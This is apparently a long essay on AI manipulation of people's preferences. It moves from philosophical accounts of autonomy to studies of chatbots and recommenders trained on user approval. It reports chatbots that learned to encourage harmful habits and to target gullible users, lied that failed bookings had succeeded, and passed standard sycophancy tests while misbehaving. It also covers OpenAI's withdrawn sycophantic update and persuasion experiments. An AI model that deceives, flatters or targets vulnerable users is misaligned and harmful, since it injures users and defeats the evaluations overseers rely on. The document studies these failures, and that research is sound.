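De Marco and Cyr describe Mele's case of a goddess who designs an embryo so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a particular action thirty years later. An objection based on bypassing people's capacities doesn't apply here, because Ernie had no capacities to bypass when she designed the embryo. An AI tutor that shaped a child from infancy could raise a more realistic version of the problem, because the child would have no earlier values to override and no earlier self who could object.

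Everyday influences are also a problem for historical accounts, because many of them may bypass people's reasoning. Mele thinks it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether a manipulator caused his urge that day. So bypassing reasoning can't be all that is wrong with manipulation. A historical account also has to include how much the influence changed the person and whether they can still undo the change, so its verdicts will be a matter of degree.

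### Whether the changed person really endorses anything

The argument's second premise is that the changed person endorses the new values. This is doubtful for the yes-man, because she would regret the whole change if the AI suggested that she should. Her approval doesn't depend on what she is approving, so it isn't the result of reflection, even if it is sincere.

A defender of the change could reply that people are free to be followers. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that someone could autonomously want to act at another's command. But other philosophers hold that autonomy requires *substantive independence*, so nobody under another's command is autonomous, even if they chose to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requirement risks reserving autonomy for ways of life that the theorist approves of.

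We can judge the yes-man without settling that dispute. A nun who has taken a vow of obedience can usually say what would make her break it, but the yes-man would have to ask the AI what should make her stop deferring to it. Some accounts also hold that a person's reasoning counts as self-government only if she trusts herself, so other people can take away her self-government by destroying that trust. This describes the yes-man well if the AI made her deferential by undermining her confidence.

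The premise is much more plausible for the fanatic. Weimer notes that a manipulator can place new values at the centre of someone's identity, so that the person judges everything else by them. Ada may reason well, know a great deal about stamps and give good reasons for collecting them, but she would judge her friends and her job by whether they leave enough time for stamps, without ever asking whether she should collect less to see her friends more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* mention a related idea from the philosopher Bernard Berofsky, who uses the term "barriers to objectivity" for inner states that persist because the person doesn't review them in the light of experience.

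However, this is also true of many commitments that nobody would want to disown. Most parents don't regularly reconsider whether to love their children. Ada's failure to question her love of stamps is a reason to ask how it arose, but it doesn't show that her endorsement is false.

### Wants that adapt to what is available

The third premise says that serving people means satisfying the values they have. The social theorist Jon Elster challenged a similar idea with the fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour. Fencing them off would then frustrate none of his present wants. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his indifference can't justify the fence.

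Elster called this *adaptive preference formation*. It differs from deliberately training oneself to want only what is within reach, as a Stoic might, because the fox's preferences change without his noticing.

An AI could change a person's preferences without persuading them, by taking away an option until they no longer want it. If Ada's assistant controlled her shopping account and stopped ordering seeds, she might decide after a year without planting that gardening had always been a chore. She would sincerely believe this, and the assistant could then report that she no longer wanted seeds.

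But an adapted preference isn't always bad. Someone who goes blind may come to care more about music than they ever did about painting, and it would be absurd to tell them that this love isn't theirs. An investigator could learn more by restoring the missing option. If Ada starts gardening again once she can get seeds, her indifference depended on the shortage. If she doesn't, she may have found that she likes other things better, or she may have permanently lost the wish to garden.

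### Experiences that change the judge

Laurie Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a person's later judgement can make a nudge legitimate. In her work on *transformative experiences*, Paul has also explained why later judgements can be hard to interpret. These experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and change what they care about. In her best-known example, someone has the chance to become a vampire. No human knows what being a vampire is like, and all the vampires recommend it, but they are judging by what they care about now that they are vampires.

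Having a child is an everyday example. Beforehand, people can't know what being a parent will be like for them, so they can't judge it reliably. Afterwards, they judge it by standards the child has helped to form, so they may approve only because their standards have changed.

Paul suggests that people can still choose such an experience rationally if their aim is to discover what it is like and who they will become. Ada could have asked an AI for a new passion with that aim, but her assistant never gave her the choice.

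Real cases of radical change also count against the simplest historical accounts. De Marco and Cyr report that some philosophers cite new parents and religious converts, who change radically without foreseeing or controlling it. We generally treat these people's new values as their own. But usually nobody selects a new parent's values because they are easy to satisfy, so these cases support the view that Ada's interest in stamps is her own more than they support the assistant's conduct.

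### Serving the person Ada has become

Even if Ada's love of stamps is now fully her own, that doesn't mean the assistant served her by producing it. A friend who meets her today and can't undo the change should probably help with the collection, because refusing would only make her unhappy. That is a reason to respect the wants she has now, but it doesn't show that anyone was entitled to create them.

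The argument conflates these two questions, and so does an AI's reward if it counts all satisfaction equally. Scoring the AI by what Ada would have wanted if the AI had not influenced her keeps the questions separate. But the AI would then have no incentive to give her stamps once she wanted them, so someone else would have to supply them.

### Whose verdict could serve as a test

Engineers may still hope that some version of the person can tell them whether a change was acceptable. The table compares five possible judges. It includes two changes that most people would welcome: an addict recovers, though he had been content with his drug, and Elsa leaves the cult that venerates jazz.

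| Judge | Stamp fanatic | Yes-man | Contented addict who recovers | Elsa leaves the cult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | Fails if she would have refused | Fails unless she wanted to defer | Fails | Fails |
| Later self | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Both | Fails if she would have refused | Fails unless she wanted to defer | Fails | Fails |
| Later self who knows how the change happened | May well pass | Passes if the AI gives the account | Probably passes | Probably passes |
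| Later self after time away from the AI | Passes if the change is permanent | May fail | Passes unless he relapses | Probably passes |

Asking whether **the earlier self** would have approved of the change protects best against yes-men, because few people would agree in advance to lose their judgement. It protects less well against fanatics, since Ada might not have minded the prospect of a new hobby. It also blocks improvements, as initial scoring does. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot serves its user's initial preferences and so encourages unhealthy patterns of thought that he would have come to question.

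People usually approve of the change afterwards whether or not the AI manipulated them, so their approval is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all large changes are manipulative. People approve afterwards of 90% of the honest changes and 99% of the manipulative ones, because the AI selected the manipulative changes for the approval they produce. If someone approves, the probability that the AI manipulated them rises from 50% to about 52%. If they complain, it falls to about 9%. This can happen when the AI optimises for the same approval that investigators rely on. If the AI were worse at winning approval, more manipulated people would complain, and approval would then be some reassurance.

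**Requiring both selves to agree** rules out any change that the earlier self rejects. But if engineers only compared Ada before and after each step, an AI could evade this test by changing her gradually. Suppose every version of her would accept losing 5% of her remaining commitment to the garden in a month. After two years, 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, of her original commitment would remain, and no version of her would have objected to that month's change. To detect the overall loss, the engineers would have to compare her with Ada as she was when she first met the AI.

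**An informed later self** knows how the change came about. According to Weimer, Christman later replaced his historical conditions with a test of this kind, under which a value is autonomous only if the person wouldn't feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection on the process that produced it.

As with the reports about poisoned hives, telling Ada the truth works best when the manipulation relied on something hidden. If she simply enjoys stamps, learning the truth gives her no reason to stop. People who learn that an advertisement made them like a song often go on liking it. Christman noted in 1991 that conditioning can be strong enough to survive full knowledge of its source. Weimer objects that a person's present mind determines their answer, so the test will struggle to distinguish the psychological twins. The twins would hear different histories and might react differently,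 unless the brainwashers had also made both of them indifferent to where their values came from.

The yes-man will approve of any account the AI gives of how she changed. Someone else would have to tell her what the AI did, and she might then ask the AI what to make of it. An investigator could show her two incompatible accounts, one in which the AI caused her deference for her own good and one in which it had no influence on her. If she approved of whichever account the AI currently recommended, her approval would show only that she defers to the AI. The fanatic would pass this check, because she could accept the true account, reject the false one and still keep working on her album.

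Somebody also has to decide what counts as being informed and reflective. Philosophers often describe a person's ideal preferences as those they would have with full information, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues point out that these requirements are themselves preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true wishes emerge in emotional moments, and they might not accept what they would decide when calm. An AI that could change these views as well could choose which state of mind the person trusts to judge the change.

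Time away from the AI is the most promising test for a yes-man whose deference the AI has to keep renewing. After a few months she may start to make her own decisions and be appalled by the earlier ones. But if the AI has permanently damaged her trust in herself, she may find another adviser instead. A permanent fanatic will come back as committed as she left. How often real users keep beliefs that a chatbot encouraged is an empirical question.

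Fading doesn't prove manipulation either. It shows that the value needed the AI to sustain it, but some good values also need support. Daniel might lose his hard-won love of jazz if he stopped going to concerts, and a recovered addict might relapse without his support group.

### Good changes that the person would have refused

Consulting a different earlier self gives the right answer for the recovering addict and Elsa, but it doesn't work for everyone. Before he took the drug, the addict might have begged anyone to get him off it, and Elsa, before she met the cult, might have been horrified by what she would become. But someone born into the cult has no earlier self to consult, and the test would also count against a convert whose younger self despised religion.

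We could instead ask which change leaves the person better able to judge. Outside the cult, Elsa can still listen to its arguments, meet its members and decide to rejoin, whereas inside it she couldn't seriously consider leaving. This comparison works even if neither version of her is right about jazz. It also counts against both the fanatic, who can't seriously consider life without stamps, and the yes-man, who can't seriously consider anything the AI advises against.

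A better result still doesn't excuse every method. Suppose one AI gets Elsa out of the cult by answering her questions honestly over several months, and another does it with the cult's own drugs and psychological techniques. She might end up with the same values, restored judgement and gratitude either way. If only the first AI acted acceptably, her later judgement can't show that, which is why Ammann judges the legitimacy of a change by the process that produced it. Some people would accept the second method if nothing else could work, as they accept treating some patients against their will. But an AI that could decide when this exception applied could use it on anyone whose values it found inconvenient.

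Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it becomes unclear what alignment with a person means once that person's preferences change. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of matching its user's preferences, and that the people with a stake in these standards should negotiate them. Such standards could forbid an assistant from changing a user's preferences to make its own job easier, even if the user was pleased afterwards. They could also allow it to tell Elsa the truth about the cult even when she didn't want to hear it.

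This would avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later selves, but people would still have to agree on the standards. If an AI had already made many of them fanatics or yes-men, their agreement would be no better evidence than Ada's approval of her stamps.

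## What models learn when they are trained on people's approval

Companies use thumbs-up ratings to train AI models because the ratings cost almost nothing to collect, though they may be poor evidence that a model has served the user. One likely result is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than say what is accurate. Experiments can show whether such training also produces manipulation, and the earliest used recommender systems with simulated audiences.

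### Recommenders with simulated audiences

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a simple news site whose recommender had to predict which article each reader would click. Showing an article at the top always increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who didn't care for the top article became less likely to return. The recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by predicting better, by making readers more predictable, or by driving away the unpredictable ones.

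Readers' interests changed under every training method, because the simulation worked that way. But they changed faster and further when the researchers trained 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Recommenders were always scored on accuracy, and only the training method differed. A recommender that happened to make its readers predictable scored well, so the method copied it. Moving recommenders between audiences, so that none benefited from changes it had caused, solved the problem in two simpler tests but not on the news site.

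*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Kasirzadeh and Evans, describes a recommender that learned to polarise simulated users. It made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. With a left-leaning user, it first tested reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked but which, in this simulation, strengthened left-wing views. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles and got clicks. It did the reverse with right-leaning users, but did not try to polarise centrists because it had no way to do so. A crude recommender that tried sources at random and then repeated the most successful one earned similar rewards. Polarising users was hardly necessary for a good score, but repeated training runs kept producing that strategy.

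Companies now train recommenders on live feedback too. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a fully deployed video recommender. In live tests, training on users' own reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a model that predicts those reactions. The report argues that direct feedback reflects users' real preferences and so leaves the system less room to exploit errors in its reward. Direct feedback avoids the predicting model's errors, but the recommender could still increase its reward by influencing the people who give the feedback.

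### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did the best-known experiment of this kind with chatbots. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeated this cycle:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, each with a different opening situation.
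2. Another language model takes the user's side and rates the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes answers like those in the first group more likely and answers like those in the second less likely.

The cycle continued until ratings stopped rising. There were four settings:

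| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user is tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Support for the temptation | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Good news, or at least no mention of an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
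| Risky acts: the user is unsure about something like skipping medication | The user's good mood after going ahead | To leave out the dangers, so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics: the user's question reveals their own view | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved almost faultlessly, apart from giving some bad advice on risky acts and tending to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles and became more extreme. On the most dangerous therapy topics, the share of conversations with susceptible users that a language model judged harmful rose to 100%.

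The speed surprised the researchers because the training cycle had no way of searching for harmful answers. It relied on random variation in what the chatbot wrote, and the chatbot's earlier safety training discouraged the answers that scored best. Slight lapses that earned slightly higher ratings were apparently enough to start the process. Some of the habits also spread beyond the behavior being trained, so that a chatbot trained only on risky acts lied about bookings too. The same training also made Gemma-2 models much more harmful, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

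### Singling out the susceptible

Many people would thank a therapist for an uncomfortable truth, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users in the therapy setting into a susceptible group, who gave high ratings for harmful support, and a group who didn't. The chatbot could read notes about each user, like those a commercial chatbot keeps in its memory. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

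Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving well with almost everyone else. In one example, a man called Mateo asks for help with his anger after shouting at his kitchen staff and his wife. The chatbot praised his courage and offered to explore the causes when notes about him described him as independent. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

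An example with invented ratings shows how a model can get higher ratings by targeting susceptible users. Suppose these users rate encouragement 9 and honesty 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honesty 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that is honest with everyone gets an average rating of 7.92, and one that encourages everyone gets 2.14. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and is honest with the rest gets 8.02. The gain is tiny, and it depends on telling the groups apart, because encouragement has a higher expected rating than honesty only when the chance that a user is susceptible exceeds about 55%.

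The chatbot could do this without a description of anyone's character. In one follow-up, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target susceptible users by colour faster than it had by the word "gullible", perhaps because that word initially made it more careful. In another follow-up, there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to judge from how the conversation continued. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others. Since the groups were equally large, about one in five of the harmful conversations was with someone who would have preferred honesty.

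In all of these follow-ups, half of the users were susceptible. The 2% result came from notes that made it nearly obvious who was susceptible, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot would find a rare group from faint clues. That would be harder, although a company with millions of users would have far more examples of the rare group to train on.

### What averages and standard tests miss

If a chatbot harms all of the susceptible 2% of users and nobody else, 98% of its conversations look fine. An inspector who read 100 conversations at random would have a 13% chance of seeing no harm. Average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the harm either, because it would rise slightly.

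Standard tests can miss the problem completely. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language on their trained chatbots. The first sycophancy test asks quiz questions and checks whether hints about what the user believes change the chatbot's accuracy. The second asks for comments on a poem, argument or solution, and checks whether they become kinder when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test asks for the ends of unfinished sentences. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the paper, give the combined scores, where higher is worse:

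| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

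The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users and the one that encouraged risky acts both scored slightly better than the original on all three tests. The one that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as the original. None of the test questions came from a user with the traits that triggered the behaviour, so more questions like them wouldn't have exposed it.

A better test would be to send the chatbot the same message with different notes about the user, as in Mateo's case, and compare the answers. This resembles Armstrong's sensitivity test, except that the tester changes the description of the person rather than the reward function. But the tester has to guess which details matter, and few would think of favourite colours. The company that trained the chatbot can instead inspect conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually can't obtain.

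A chatbot's written reasoning is weak evidence for or against harmful intent, because it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, which its training had never involved. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, though occasionally it openly described manipulating someone. An inspector who searched it for plans to harm people would mostly find expressions of concern.

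The remedies only partly helped. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Yet the resulting chatbot scored better than the original on all three tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have concluded that it had fixed the problem.

Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. When someone wanted a film festival pass and the booking tool failed, the chatbot suggested that reading so many subtitles might be tiring. The filtering model often missed this kind of manipulation. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the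 chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

### How far the simulation carries

Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable. Their booking tool always failed, and users who took a risk always enjoyed it. The simulated users were language models following instructions, and the main chatbot was small even by the standards of 2024. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how often real chatbots behave like this.

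The researchers reply that the simulation needs to be realistic only for a minority, since the chatbot can learn to target a small group. This is a fair answer to the complaint that most people wouldn't reward such advice, but it holds only if some people would, if they press the button often enough to affect training, and if the chatbot can recognise them.

They avoided using real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They point instead to a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, where training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. Paid raters are usually harder to manipulate than users, because the model has no information about the individual who will rate its answer.

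### Approval from real users

A team at Meta has since trained a chatbot on the approval of real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart symbols that people can add to messages from the company's assistant. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained a model to predict which messages would, then used its predictions as part of the reward for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on live traffic, each with at least a million prompts:

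| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts for every 100,000 messages. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions. The model that predicted hearts tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely reward them. It was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

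The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often add a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as the average message to get one. It sometimes said goodbye over and over to people who hadn't finished, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. What a system learns depends heavily on which sign of approval its designers count. Training a recommender to maximise viewing time, for example, would not reward it for encouraging people to leave.

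None of this was as bad as what happened in the simulation. Two-thirds or more of the reward still came from helpfulness and safety, and a penalty kept the chatbot close to its original behaviour. But Han and colleagues broke down their results by what people used the chatbot for, which wouldn't show whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a more serious failure in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

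The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably amplified the problem, since they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't report testing the ratings on their own, so the episode is consistent with the simulation's results but doesn't confirm that the ratings caused the sycophancy.

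OpenAI's checks before release also depended on approval. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the model did well on the company's standard tests. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong. It had trained the model partly on users' approval, so judging the result by users' approval was likely to have the same faults.

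OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That weighting should help with flattery that people soon tire of. But in Carroll's model, a longer planning horizon also makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile, so long-term satisfaction isn't a safe target either.

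ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The excessive flattery was obvious within days because so many of them saw it. Behaviour aimed at 2% of users would have affected 10 million people and been much less conspicuous.

### Newer models and vulnerable customers

More recent models can treat vulnerable people differently without being trained on those people's approval. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) gave 15 assistants a sales goal on behalf of the business using them. The nine open models among them pushed the target product or option in 13.9% of replies without a goal and in 54.1% with an explicit one. The rate of exploitative replies was 6.7 percentage points higher for customers who mentioned distress than for otherwise similar customers, and 10.4 points higher for those who mentioned money trouble. When the instructions included an incentive, these differences grew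 to 11.6 and 15.8 points.

But GPT-5.4-mini went easier on customers with money trouble, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never pursued the sales goal. So a model that can recognise vulnerable people won't necessarily target them. The goal here came from the instructions, so the experiment doesn't repeat the one by Williams and colleagues. But it makes one of their assumptions more plausible, because it shows that current assistants often respond to signs of vulnerability in an ordinary message.

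### Exploiting people without changing them

None of the chatbot experiments produced a fanatic or a yes-man. The susceptible users in the therapy setting were gullible from the start, and the chatbot learned to find them. Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in someone's values. Their conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and each began with a new user, so training couldn't reward a change that took longer. They also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and the chatbot was not much more harmful than before.

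Sycophancy is almost the reverse of Armstrong's second case, since the model agrees with whatever the person proposes. Agreeing may be the easier way to earn approval. An AI that has to supply Ada with a garden or a stamp collection gains by steering her towards whichever is easier to provide. A chatbot that only has to praise her hobby can praise either equally well, so it gains nothing by changing her mind about which is better.

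Training on approval could reward a model for changing people's preferences if some people are harder to please than others. Suppose Ada gives a thumbs-up only to answers that correct her mistakes, and reliable corrections are difficult to produce. A chatbot that gradually taught her to prefer compliments would then get more approval for less accurate work. The recommender simulations contain changes of this kind, but their designers decided in advance how recommendations would alter people's interests. Ratings from real users can't show how preferences actually change, because a thumbs-up records what Ada thought of one answer, not whether her standards have shifted over time.

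## Measuring changes of belief and behaviour in experiments with people

Experiments can show whether people's views have shifted, which ratings can't. Researchers ask people what they think, have them talk to an AI, and then ask again. If the researchers randomly assign people to different AIs, a difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the AI and not from the kind of person who chose to use it.

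### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments of this kind with the model Gemini 3 Pro. They covered three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 participants in total. Each person first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy. Chance then decided what happened next:

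- Some people turned over cards with mostly one-sided arguments and didn't talk to an AI.
- Some exchanged at least five rounds of messages with an AI that had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- Some talked to an AI that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Everyone then marked their view again. People who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint. The rest counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

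The researchers also asked people to act on their views. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus, which was $3 in the US. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and stake an extra bonus on the division they had chosen. In the health experiments, participants compared two food supplements, and could ask to consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. The researchers explained afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

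The table shows how many people did each thing, with odds ratios comparing the AI with the cards in brackets. For example, 65% of people switched funds after talking to the AI with manipulative instructions, which is odds of 1.87 to 1. The odds with cards were 0.54 to 1, so the ratio is 3.44. A ratio of 1 means the AI and the cards did equally well.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
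|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
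| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The AI had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. The AI also changed views more than behaviour. The differences in donations, requests for an adviser and payments for supplements were all small enough that they could be due to chance.

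Part of the gap between topics comes from the cards. The odds ratio compares the AI with the cards, so it is higher when the cards are less persuasive. The health cards strengthened the views of 58% of people and the finance cards only 17%, perhaps because the health cards looked like reviews by ordinary users. People also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, which the researchers think may be due to its safety training.

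Results also differed by country, with India differing significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to sign, pay or ask for advice, although fewer of them strengthened their views. On policy, Americans were more likely than British participants to strengthen their views and to donate. But these comparisons combine participants who read cards with those who talked to an AI, and Akbulut and colleagues don't report the AI's effect separately for each country. Indian participants may simply have been more willing to sign a petition, whether they had read cards or talked to an AI.

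### More manipulation without more effect

In the policy experiments, another language model checked the AI's replies for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the AI that only had a hidden goal. The instruction to manipulate therefore more than tripled the frequency of manipulative replies, but it made almost no difference to how many people switched sides, strengthened their view, signed or donated.

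Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move in the direction the AI was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, though, and an AI might try guilt mainly on people who are already resisting it.

The counts are also rough, because the language model that looked for tactics was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to include difficult ones.

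In health, 55% of people switched supplements when the AI was instructed to manipulate them, compared with 41% when it wasn't. In finance, the instruction also led more people to strengthen their views. Akbulut and colleagues didn't count tactics in those conversations, so we can't tell whether the tactics made the difference. But the policy results show that counting tactics is a poor way to estimate an AI's influence. The count would have made one AI look several times as dangerous as the other, although they influenced people about equally.

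### What moved people instead

Facts, or statements that sound like facts, seem to matter more than these tactics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation, an AI told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points out of 100, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Techniques from psychology did less well than facts and evidence, and moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

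Across the eight strategies tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors may have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

One part of this research comes close to the kind of AI that Armstrong worried about, because the system chose its words for their effect on what a person thought. The researchers trained a model to predict how far each possible reply would move the listener. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, as much as that of a far larger commercial model. Among the open models, the method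 also increased the number of claims and slightly reduced their accuracy.

Hause Lin and colleagues found similar effects on voters before real elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). The Canadian and Polish experiments had about 1,500 and 2,100 participants. Scientific American reports that many people still felt the effect a month later. Arguments backed by evidence, true or not, again worked particularly well. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so its influence didn't depend on hiding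 that goal.

A correlation between claims and persuasion doesn't prove that the claims cause the persuasion. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested this more directly. It matched AI systems against people including champion debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers then made the AI write messages as short and as slow as a debater's, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. People also enjoyed talking to the restricted AI slightly less, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell furthest.

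It is unclear whether this counts as manipulation. DeepMind's definition of rational persuasion requires that the evidence hold up when the person examines it, and hardly anyone can examine 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasts about 15 minutes. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up. An AI that gave Ada forty facts about stamps might use no recognised manipulative tactic and still leave her unable to judge them.

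### How long the changes last

Most of the opinion change in these experiments faded, whereas an engineered fanatic would stay committed. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 study followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

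Changes in behaviour were just as short-lived. In another of the 2026 experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers gave people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

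These results make it unlikely that a single political conversation turns many people into fanatics, but they don't rule out a few, because an average doesn't show how the effect is distributed. A lasting effect of 1.9 points could mean that everyone moved by 1.9 points, or that 4% of people moved by 47.5 points and the rest went back to their old views. To find out which, researchers would have to question the people who changed most again.

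### Stronger beliefs without a change of side

A test that counts only people who switch sides will miss an AI that strengthens a belief someone already holds, such as Ada's belief about pesticides and bees.

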